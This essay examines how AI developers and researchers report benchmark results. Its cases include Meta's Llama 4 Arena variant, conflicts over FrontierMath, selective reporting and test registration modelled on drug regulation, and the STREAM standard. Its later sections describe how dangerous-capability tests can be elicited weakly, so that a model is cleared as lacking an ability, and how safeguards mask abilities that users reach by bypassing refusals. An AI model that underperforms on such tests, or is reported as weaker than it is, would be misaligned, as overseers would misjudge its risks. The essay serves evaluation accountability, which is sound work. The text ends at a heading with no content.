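In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Willison's *llama 4* reproduces the announcement, which said in a single sentence that Maverick offered "a best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and that "an experimental chat version" of it scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that score was higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly lower than that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

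Testers soon noticed that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Meta explained that it had tuned the leaderboard model for conversation, which the site's voters reward. When the operators added the released version, it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests. They also said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the leaderboard model was customized, in a statement that Willison (2025) copied on his blog.

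Meta technically disclosed the difference with the words "experimental chat version", but a reader who doesn't already know about the two versions will take the phrase as a detail about Maverick. In the same sentence, Meta also paired one model's cost with another model's score, a combination that nobody could buy.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account is strong evidence because he was a senior insider, but he was leaving on bad terms and has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

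Reporting each benchmark score from whichever model variant did best can raise a whole table of scores. Suppose one variant scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 60 and 80. A table that shows 80 for both suggests that one model achieved both scores, when neither variant did. A developer can prevent this by reporting every score from a single model that customers can use.

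### When the developer has a stake in the test

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and promoted it partly with a result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, report that OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and that OpenAI and Epoch AI, the research group that made it, had agreed not to disclose this until o3 came out. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Later models have superseded o3, but a similar conflict of interest could arise with any new benchmark.

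Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that such behavior "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and somebody has to pay for good benchmarks, which are expensive. But readers could not allow for a connection they didn't know about. Even a developer that kept its promise would also benefit from access to the problems, because its researchers could practice on similar ones.

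Epoch AI, or any other benchmark maker, can check whether a developer's access to the questions has inflated its model's score by withholding some of them. Suppose a model gets 60 percent right on 250 questions its developer has seen, but only 40 percent on another 50 the developer has never seen. That gap is more than two and a half standard errors, so if the two sets are equally hard, the developer would need to explain it.

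Some developers now report results on benchmarks they built themselves. According to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, Anthropic highlighted results on four benchmarks when it released Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic had built one of them, BioMysteryBench, which tests biology. The result may be right, and a developer may have good reason to write new questions if its models already answer the old ones well. But the people who write the questions usually know what their own model is good at, so a result on a developer's own benchmark deserves less weight until outsiders have run rival models on it, each with suitable settings.

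Publishing such a benchmark in full would help outsiders check it but would also let every developer train on it. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend disclosing the procedures but keeping questions secret while they are still in use.

The choice of testing day can also affect results. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran their own set of about 100 everyday tasks once a day in late August 2026. The top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. Developers change models after release, but a test this small would also reorder closely matched models by chance. If a score typically varies by 2 points from day to day, the best of fifteen days will be about 3.5 points above average.

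### A search for strategic reporting

These cases show that developers sometimes select their results, but not how common or harmful the practice is. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of it across the industry and found no statistically significant evidence.

They put models and benchmarks on a single scale with the formula score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns C − D into a score from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets its steepness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

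Ho and colleagues then sorted the benchmarks by whether any of eight leading developers had ever reported a result on them. If developers train for the benchmarks they advertise, or report scores selectively, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on the rest. They compared nine reported benchmarks with ten unreported ones, all from 2024 or later to keep the two sets similar in difficulty.

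The models looked 0.12 units better on the reported benchmarks. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the benchmarks into random groups. Depending on which benchmark anchored the scale, between 10 and 37 percent of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent before they rule out chance.

Ho and colleagues describe 0.12 units as a sixth of a year's progress, but at their own estimate of 0.55 units a year, it is more than a fifth, or about two and a half months. That is small for someone tracking progress over a decade but large for a buyer comparing the leading models, because the ten best were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

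The result is evidence against the suspicion that scores on developers' favorite benchmarks are greatly inflated. The test would probably have detected inflation equal to a full year of progress, but with only nineteen benchmarks it could easily have missed inflation equal to a few months. FDA's advertising regulation forbids drug companies to use a finding of "no significant difference" to deny that a real difference may exist, and the same caution applies here.

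The design also misses several kinds of selection. A benchmark counts as reported if any developer reported it even once, so the test would not detect a company that publishes its coding score only in good years. The test also averages over all models, which would dilute heavy inflation by a single company. Chatbot Arena was not among the 38 benchmarks. The researchers excluded systems that developers had built around one benchmark, and where a model had scores from several setups, they kept the highest. Both choices make sense for measuring general progress, but they remove some evidence relevant to selective reporting.

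Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the study and employed two of its five authors. The researchers disclosed this and published their code, so skeptics can try other ways of sorting the benchmarks.

### Academic studies of outdated models

University researchers can make AI look weaker than it is by testing an old or cheap model and drawing conclusions about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked for this in 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They could score the models in 12,668 of these papers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method.

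The study measured how far each paper's models were behind the best publicly available model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. This measure leaves out the months between testing and publication, so the results are even older by the time readers see them.

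Some gap was inevitable, because any paper that doesn't test the best model falls behind by definition. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because only 18.4 percent of the papers with full text available stated when the researchers ran their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may be unusually careful in other ways, but the typical gap could well be much smaller than the headline figure.

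About 52 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Reasoning models can work through a problem before answering, but only 21 percent of full-text papers on these models disclosed whether the researchers had switched this ability on.

Small handicaps in a test can compound. If nine features of the test each preserve 90 percent of a model's ability, and their effects multiply, only 39 percent remains (0.9^9). Gringras and Salahshoor offer this as an illustration and warn that the effects interact in practice.

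Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that findings from models behind the frontier are wrong. A newer model might fail too, and a study of a cheap model is useful to a clinic that can afford nothing else. The harm comes when a paper's abstract states that "AI" cannot diagnose patients and a legislator reads only the abstract. Naming the model, the settings and the test date there would take one sentence. For the other details, they propose a 13-item checklist.

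### Drug rules on the misuse of studies

FDA's two lists of misleading practices cover many of these choices when drug companies make them in presenting clinical studies. The table shows where each rule appears in 21 CFR 202.1(e). Paragraph (e)(6) lists practices that are always unlawful, and (e)(7) lists practices that may be unlawful.

| Drug rule | Benchmark equivalent | Where the match fails |
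|---|---|---|
| (6)(xvii): no favorable data from doses outside the approved label | A score reached with more tries, tools or computing than customers get | Nobody approves a "dose" for a model, and some customers can pay for more |
| (6)(ii): no unproven claim to be better than another drug | Testing a rival with weaker settings | A rival drug has an approved dose; a rival model's best settings may be unknown |
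| (6)(xiv): no misleading statistics pooled from insignificant or dissimilar studies | One average over unlike benchmarks or different variants | A careful index can be informative, as Ho and colleagues' scale is |
| (6)(xv): no claim of equivalence based on "no significant difference" | "Matches Brand X" after a small test | Close match |
| (6)(iii): no favorable findings that newer, more credible evidence has invalidated | An old score, after the model has changed or the questions have leaked | The rule covers only favorable findings, so outdated failures escape it |
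| (7)(iii): no retrospective analysis to find results the study does not soundly support | Searching for the best-looking subset of questions | A drug trial has a written plan to check against; many benchmark tests have none |
| (7)(ii): no average without its range of variation | A score without an error range | A benchmark needs two ranges, one for the choice of questions and one for repeated runs |
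| (7)(iv): no distorting tables or graphs | A shortened axis or missing labels | Close match |

The rule on doses is the hardest to transfer because it depends on the approved label. A workable substitute for the approved dose is the default setting, which is what a customer gets without changing anything or paying extra. A developer could report the score at that setting first, then any higher score with the cost of getting it. Tests for dangerous abilities need the highest score first.

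The drug rules also apply only to companies that promote their own products. Similar rules for AI could have covered Meta's announcement of Llama 4, but not a professor who tests an old model. For academic papers, journal editors and reviewers would have to ask for the missing details.

### A benchmark claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer launches a coding model called Atlas 2 with the line "Atlas 2 solves 94% of RepairBench. Brand X manages just 35%." Both numbers are accurate, but Atlas 2 had eight tries at each task and Brand X had one. The developer also chose Atlas 2 from ten variants based on their RepairBench scores, and doesn't mention five other benchmarks it ran.

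To make an honest claim, the developer would have to choose its variant using other tasks and then test both models under the same conditions. The result, again with invented figures, might read as follows. If a slide has room for only one sentence, the developer should use the first.

> On the first try, Atlas 2 solved 30% of RepairBench's 500 tasks (likely range 26–34%) and Brand X solved 35% (31–39%). When a task counted as solved if any of eight tries succeeded, Atlas 2 solved 94% and Brand X solved 97%. Both had the same tools and a limit of $1 per try. In November 2026, we tested the version of Atlas 2 now on sale, which we had chosen from ten candidates using a separate set of tasks. Atlas 2 beat Brand X on two of the six benchmarks we ran. All six results, with settings, are at this link.

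## Accounting for attempts and tests that were not published

Readers of the rewritten Atlas 2 claim have to trust the developer's statement that it ran six benchmarks. If the developer ran twenty and mentioned only six, checking the published results would not reveal the other fourteen, because all six results could be correct.

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the failure to publish disappointing results the "file drawer problem", after the drawers where researchers leave them. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case. Suppose 100 teams each test a useless drug, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing that the drug works. About five teams will get a positive result by chance. If only those teams publish, a doctor who reads every published paper will see about five successes and no failures.

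When a test measures a dangerous ability, a developer may prefer not to publish the model's successes. It might run ten hacking tests, find that its model breaks in on two of them, and describe only the other eight in its model report. All eight descriptions would be accurate, but a legislator who read them would conclude that the model cannot hack.

An outsider can reliably find unpublished tests only by comparing the published results with a list of all the tests. The list must predate the results, because a developer that writes it afterwards can leave out the same tests. *Registration* means recording a test and its planned analysis with an outside party before anyone knows the result.

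### What FDA's files revealed about antidepressants

The FDA has long had such a list for new drugs. Companies send it their plans before a trial begins, and they must report the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials to get a drug approved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

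| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Journals agreed with FDA | Journals made it look positive | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94 percent) looked positive. The FDA knew of 74 trials and judged 38 of them (51 percent) positive. The drugs' advantage over a placebo also looked 32 percent larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. The drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's data, so selective publication exaggerated a real effect. The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

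Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. Six others were never published. The remaining two appeared only in a combined paper. Its abstract highlighted a significant benefit, which the researchers got by handling dropouts differently from the main analysis the FDA had used.

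The journals' exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale. On the same scale, the newer drugs' effect was 0.24 in FDA's data. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the labels clearly approved. Four drugs are a small sample, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of the improvement even without new rules.

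### Whether registration changes results

Since 2000, researchers have been able to register trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American website. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8 percent) did. The researchers who ran the trials had registered all 25 of the later ones before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

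Registration makes it harder to choose the measure of success afterwards. A heart trial can record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure, artery width and much else. If a team tests a useless drug on ten unrelated measures, it has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding a significant difference on at least one. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If those teams had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, between 48 and 56 percent of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the old rate.

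However, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so their teams could not have registered on the website before starting. They registered before publishing instead, which is a weaker safeguard. Kaplan and Irvin also acknowledge that ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to improve on it, and that the institute had become more involved in running the trials. They found no sign that the later trials used tougher comparisons, since about 60 percent of both the earlier and later trials used a placebo. They conclude that their study cannot show what caused the fall.

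Other studies differ on the effect of registration. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favorable results in 89 percent of unregistered trials and 64 percent of registered ones. But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a study of new cancer drugs, found no such difference. The study suggests that companies may have registered trials early when they expected them to succeed.

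*How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* covers 83 large registered heart trials with disclosed results. Of the industry-funded trials, 55 percent succeeded, compared with 25 percent of the others. Registration therefore does not always lower the success rate to 8 percent. The evidence that a list made beforehand exposes missing results is much stronger than the evidence that registration stops people from hiding them.

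### Who makes researchers comply

In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. The next year, the rate of registration rose 73 percent in five months, according to Turner and colleagues. A 2007 law required researchers to register many kinds of trial and post the results publicly, with fines for those who did not.

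The government has hardly used those fines. Turner and colleagues report that more than $5 billion had accrued uncollected, apparently for lack of political will. Many journals that support the registration rule also still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all.

An AI register would probably depend on people who can withhold something developers want. A leaderboard operator could refuse to rank a model that has no registered test, and a hospital could refuse to buy it. They would have to keep refusing, which the journals did not do.

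### 372 problems out of about 4,000

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error ruined the argument in one, and the other two depended on that manuscript.

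The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them (372 ÷ 4,000). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that it fully solved 63 percent of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those it tried. The same release supports at least four accurate headlines:

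| Headline | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|
| "AI writes 722 mathematics papers" | How many problems the papers cover |
| "AI solves or advances 372 open problems" | How many it tried |
| "AI solves or advances 372 of 4,000 open problems" | How many it fully solved |
| "AI fully solves 234 of 4,000 open problems and advances 138 more" | How OpenAI chose the problems |

Reporting the number of attempts can also make an achievement look smaller than it is. Solving 9 percent of these problems was impressive because they were open problems, which mathematicians had not managed to solve, but a reader who doesn't know that may judge the figure like a homework grade. The number of attempts should come with a comparison, just as the facts box for the travel assistant included people's results on the same task.

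Counting failed attempts also raises the computing time per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for each problem on which the model made progress (3 × 4,000 ÷ 372).

OpenAI had been less forthcoming in the summer. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an unconfirmed rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If that was right, and the failures cost as much as the successes, the success rate was about 2 percent and OpenAI spent up to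 about $100,000 per solution, including failed attempts.

In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a newer model had resolved more than 100 open problems. The group in the title, AGMAI, consists of nine prominent researchers. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them, but it describes itself as independent and its members are unpaid. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It asked any company that releases many results at once to state how many problems of comparable difficulty its models had tried and failed to solve, and to explain how it had chosen the problems.

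OpenAI disclosed the figure of about 4,000 a week later. This shows that a company will sometimes publish a denominator without being legally required to, if people whose respect it wants ask for one. OpenAI did not follow all of AGMAI's advice. The group wanted the prompts for every result, but Leech and colleagues found them for only ten. It also wanted companies to use repositories that no AI lab controls, but OpenAI used its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said it was exploring alternatives.

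OpenAI also put the number of attempted problems where some readers missed it. Its announcement mentions "statistics about the number of attempted problems" but leaves the statistics in the repository. The next day Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that "we know nothing about the failure rate". Marcus admitted to writing in a great hurry before a flight, and other readers did find the number. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) put it under the headline. Still, OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by adding "out of about 4,000" to its announcement.

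The figure of 4,000 is the number of problems, which may be smaller than the number of attempts because a model can try a problem more than once. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. This is reassuring about those results, but the others may have taken many tries.

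The choice of problems can change the rate even more. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent, five times as high. Both rates could be right if the earlier problems were easier or closer to what the model does well. A company could also raise its rate by deciding that some problems its model failed were badly posed and dropping them from the count.

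Nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure of 4,000, because no outsider had the list of problems before the model started. A dated file naming them would have been enough. In February 2026 OpenAI took part in a test that had such a list, the First Proof challenge, for which outside experts had set ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company ran a model on all ten, and it includes the attempts. Because the organizers had fixed the number of problems, OpenAI could not have reported its three best as three out of three.

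### Candidates rejected before the count begins

The denominator of a success rate may include only attempts selected from a larger set. Suppose a company uses an AI model to design 1,000 new proteins, and a specialized biology program picks the 100 most promising for a laboratory to test. Eleven of the 100 bind to their target molecules, so the company reports a success rate of 11 percent.

If none of the 900 rejected designs would have worked, the success rate for all the model's designs is about 1 percent. A chemist who can test only a hundred proteins will care about the 11 percent success rate among the tested designs. Someone judging how well the model designs proteins on its own would need both numbers.

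### What a register of AI tests could hold

Existing proposals for AI only partly account for unpublished attempts and tests. AGMAI asks for the number of failures, but only when a company announces its results. Singh and colleagues call for publishing every model variant's score, but only for Chatbot Arena.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist for AI systems that carry out research and records whether developers disclose how they selected their results. Of the 24 working systems examined, 83 percent had public code, but only 38 percent came with the random settings or step-by-step logs that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. Without those logs, a reader can't tell how many runs preceded the published one.

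Medicine has a stronger model, the *Registered Report*. Researchers send a journal their plan before they do the study, and the journal decides then whether to publish it. Turner and colleagues count more than 300 journals that offer this, but few are major medical journals. An AI conference or leaderboard could accept test plans in the same way. This would help with outside researchers, who want to be published whatever they find, but less with a developer that would rather keep a bad result private.

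The table below is a proposal for what a developer might file, using a second version of the travel assistant.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim the test is meant to support | "Usually books a round trip for one traveler" |
| Model version | Travel assistant 2.0, with the exact software build |
| Test | 100 requests, which the registrar will draw at random from a pool of 5,000 after the filing |
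| Elicitation | One try per request, the tools customers get, at most $1 of computing |
| Analysis | A booking succeeds if the dates, places and price limit all match the request; crashes count as failures |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 100 requests, whatever the score |

The *stopping rule* states when the test will end. Without one, a company could watch the score and stop when it looked good. A filing for a test of a dangerous ability would need the same items, plus the score at which the developer would consider the model dangerous. Otherwise, the developer could see a score of 30 percent and then set the threshold at 50 percent.

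The developer would file its registration after it finished adjusting the product but before it ran the scored test. The registrar should be a body that no AI company controls. Each benchmark's operator could keep its own register, but then nobody could easily see a company's failures across all benchmarks.

On the day of filing, the registrar would publish the company's name, the date and the general type of test. It would publish the full plan and the result when the company made its claim, or after twelve months if the company had made no claim by then. A buyer could then look up the company and find, for example, that it had filed fourteen tests, of which nine were reported, three were abandoned and two were overdue. Results that could help someone cause harm would need a confidential version of this process.

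Tests that a developer runs to find bugs or steer training would be exempt. Exploratory research would also be exempt, because nobody can register an unexpected finding in advance. If a developer notices that its chatbot is unusually good at chess, it should be free to report that, as long as it labels the finding exploratory. To advertise the chatbot as a strong chess player, the developer would have to register and run a new test.

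### Cheap tests, early runs and trade secrets

Drug companies run few trials, but an AI developer may run the same benchmark on hundreds of versions of a model during training. Few people would read a register of all those runs, and filing them would take engineers' time. The exemption for training avoids this by limiting registration to the tests behind developers' public claims.

But the exemption lets a developer choose its claims after it has seen hundreds of private results. If it knows its model does well on five benchmarks and badly on fifteen, it can register only the five. The register would then give a false impression overall, even though every entry was accurate. The registrar could partly fix this by requiring every developer to run and report a core set of tests, including tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would then train their models for the core set, so the registrar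 would have to keep replacing the questions.

A developer could also run a test secretly, look at the result and then register the test as though it had not been run. A drug company would find this difficult because hundreds of patients and their doctors would know about the trial, whereas perhaps three engineers would know about a software test.

The best defense is a test that the developer cannot run early. The sample filing includes such a test, because the registrar draws the 100 requests only after the company has filed. The company may have practiced on the whole pool and may know roughly how well its assistant will do, but it can't pick 100 requests on which the assistant happens to do well. The First Proof organizers went further and wrote problems that they had solved but whose solutions the developers had not seen. Such tests are expensive. First Proof needed leading experts to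 write the problems and more expert time to judge the answers, because a proof can be wrong in subtle ways.

Fresh questions also don't help if a developer never registers a test. A company that privately discovers its model can break into a bank's computer systems has a strong reason not to register a test of that ability. The result would become known only if the company were required to run the test or an outsider had access to the model.

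The third objection is that a filing could reveal to competitors what a company is about to launch. A company can avoid most of this risk by filing a sealed plan. It runs the plan through a standard formula that turns it into a short code, and gives the registrar only the code. Nobody can work out the plan from the code. When the company later publishes the plan, anyone can run it through the same formula and confirm that the company has not changed a word.

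Sealing would let a company cheat by filing ten plans, each with a different measure of success, and opening only the one that matched its results. To prevent this, the registrar would have to publish the number of sealed plans and make the company open all of them by the deadline. Competitors could still learn from the number and timing of filings, since a burst in May suggests a launch in June.

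Products that a company abandons are harder to deal with. Making the company open its test plans for those products too would show competitors which ideas it tried and gave up on, but exempting them would let unpublished results accumulate again. Drug companies accept a similar loss of secrecy because they need FDA approval, but AI developers have no such reason to accept it.

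## Reporting risks and results that cannot be made public

A register can show that a developer tested its model for a dangerous ability, but most customers will never look there. They will see the launch page, where the developer can list every success and has little commercial reason to mention a failure. Drug companies have a similar incentive, so FDA requires prescription drug advertising to present benefits and risks with "fair balance".

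### Fair balance at a model launch

A drug advertisement can violate paragraph (e)(5) of FDA's advertising regulation in three ways. It can be false or misleading about side effects, contraindications or effectiveness. It can describe the benefits in greater scope or detail than the law requires, without a balancing true summary of the risks. Or it can omit material facts, including facts about the consequences of using the drug as advertised. A company that says more about the benefits must also say more about the risks, though the risks do not need equal space.

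Other paragraphs affect which risks a company must include. It may leave out side effects unrelated to the advertised use if the approved label allows this. It generally may not replace a list of specific side effects with one general term. If it aims an advertisement at a particular group, such as elderly patients, it risks a violation unless it emphasizes the significant risks for that group.

The rule about general terms would be awkward for AI companies, many of which rely on a warning such as "AI can make mistakes," which covers errors as minor as misspelling a name and as serious as recommending a fatal dose.

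A working rule for AI could require a developer that promotes a capability to state, beside the claim, any known failure or hazard of the advertised use that would probably change a customer's decision or could cause serious harm. The developer would have to present the failure in the same medium as the claim and in similar detail, so if it gave a number for the benefit, it would also have to give one for the failure.

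Launch pages should include how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it doesn't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis published such figures for leading models in fall 2026.

A model's guessing rate is the number of its wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it left unanswered. It is easy to confuse with the share of the model's answers that are false. Suppose model A answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the other 400, or 236 questions. About 28 percent of its answers are then wrong (236 ÷ 836). Model B answers only 500 correctly but guesses wrongly on just 4 percent of the rest, so about 4 percent of its answers are wrong (20 ÷ 520). A's developer could truthfully advertise it as the more knowledgeable model, but a customer who can't check the answers might be better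 off with B.

Here is the rule applied to an invented launch of model A:

| Claim on the launch page | What belongs beside it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| "60% correct on hard factual questions" | "28% of the answers it gave were wrong" | Same line, same type size |
| "Works unsupervised for eight hours" | How often it did something the user had not allowed, and the worst case | Same screen |
| "Built for nurses" | Its error rate on nursing tasks, including doses | Every advertisement aimed at nurses |
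| "Finds security flaws in your code" | Whether it also helped testers break into systems | One sentence on the page, with a link to the model report |

The drug rule would not clearly require the last entry, because it covers the consequences of using a drug "as recommended or suggested", and no developer recommends using a model to break into other people's computers. An AI rule would have to mention misuse explicitly, since a misused model harms strangers, whereas a drug's side effects usually harm the patient. One sentence is enough in an advertisement, because a detailed account of what the model can break would mostly help attackers.

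A developer could also keep its list of known failures short by not looking for any. This is harder for drug companies because the FDA reviews a drug's trials before it approves the label. For AI, failures that outside testers and customers report should count as known. A developer that hasn't looked for serious failures in an advertised use should have to say so on the page.

### Why weak tests are tempting

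A developer wants its model to score high on a programming test. It has the opposite incentive on a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, because a low score lets it release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. The easiest way to get a low score is to test the model poorly.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that tries to expose this. Its sample text illustrates how much elicitation can matter. An invented model averages 47.3 percent under standard conditions, 52.6 percent with extra scaffolding (software that organizes the model's work), and 63.7 percent when it also gets more computing and the best of five answers is counted. Another sample treats a score below 60 percent as strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. If that threshold applied here,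 the developer could clear the model by leaving out the third test.

Safeguards can hide an ability too. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score, but a user who gets around the refusal still gets the answer. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want tests both with and without safeguards. Testing only without safeguards isn't always enough, because removing them can damage a model. In two tests of one OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher.

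Averages can also be falsely reassuring. If a model gives a correct and dangerous answer one time in twenty, its average score is 5 percent. Someone who asks fifty times has about a 92 percent chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.95^50), though a novice may not recognize it. The standard therefore usually calls for the maximum score as well as the mean.

Testing people badly causes the opposite error. If a developer gives human experts too little time or no reason to try hard, the experts score poorly, and the model looks more dangerous than it is.

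Weak elicitation is sometimes unavoidable, and a developer that describes it plainly has reported honestly. A developer is at fault in its reporting when it draws a reassuring conclusion from weak elicitation without disclosing how hard its testers tried.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its creators consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it meets a minimum and a full point if it also gives all or most of the additional details.

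| Criterion | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | | |
| 1. Purpose | The ability tested, and the kind of attacker and attack it concerns | Why the test suits them, and its main limits |
| 2. Meaning of scores | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before testing |
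| 3. Sample question | One question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether it is typical |
| **Construction and grading** | | |
| 4. Size | Number of questions the model faced | How the developer chose them, if it used only some |
| 5. Format | Multiple choice, short answer and so on | Unusual scoring; changes to the designer's method |
| 6. Answer key | Who wrote it, with their affiliation or qualifications | Quality checks |
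| 7. Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number and recruitment |
| 8. Human grading | Instructions; whether graders knew whose answers they had | Graders per answer; how they settled disagreements |
| 9. Human agreement | Whether graders largely agreed | A statistic |
| 10. AI grader | Which model | Any modifications |
| 11. AI grading | Instructions and method | A sample prompt; scores per answer |
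| 12. AI grader's accuracy | Whether anyone compared it with people or another AI grader | Level of agreement |
| **Elicitation** | | |
| 13. Version | Versions tested, and whether one matches the released model | Estimated difference in ability, if none does |
| 14. Safeguards | Which were on; whether testers tried to bypass them | How hard they tried |
| 15. Methods | Prompts, tools, scaffolding and sampling | Detailed descriptions, computing limits and any training data |
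| **Model's performance** | | |
| 16. Scores | The most relevant statistics | Clear labels; reasons for the choice |
| 17. Uncertainty | An error range | Number of runs |
| 18. Other conditions | Results with other tools or safeguards, or a statement that there are none | Figures, or the reason for having none |
| **Comparison** | | |
| 19. People tested | Number and qualifications | Recruitment and likely bias |
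| 20. Their scores | Summary statistics | Error range; differences from the model's test |
| 21. Their conditions | Time and resources allowed | Incentives; time used |
| 22. If no people | Why not | Supporting details |
| 23. Substitute | Another point of comparison | Why it is valid; main doubts |
| **Interpretation** | | |
| 24. Conclusion | Ability, risk level and what the developer did about them | Weight of each piece of evidence |
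| 25. Falsification | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them beforehand |
| 26. Forecast | Likely improvement over three to six months | Reasons; when the model family may reach a risk threshold |
| 27. Time | Some indication of how long safety staff had before release | A rough figure |
| 28. Disagreement | Whether notable doubts arose | What they were and how the developer handled them |

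A test does not normally need all 28 criteria. Criteria 7 to 9 apply when people grade the answers, and 10 to 12 apply when an AI does. Criteria 19 to 21 apply when people took the test, and 22 and 23 apply when they did not.

Criteria 2 and 25 do the most to stop a developer from explaining away a bad result, because they require the developer to state what a bad result would have looked like. Criterion 27 is easy to meet and informative, because a safety team that received the results two days before launch probably could not have changed much.

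STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by accurately describing a poor test, although readers could then see that the test was poor. The developer also supplies all the information, so a false account of its elicitation could score as well as a true one. The standard covers a single document at a single point in time, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) observes that documentation often stays the same when developers make major changes to their models.

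McCaslin and colleagues limited the first version to chemical and biological benchmarks, but most of the criteria would also suit hacking tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extends one of the ideas to comparisons between models and addresses how uncertainty about elicitation could change the ranking.

### Three model reports against the standard

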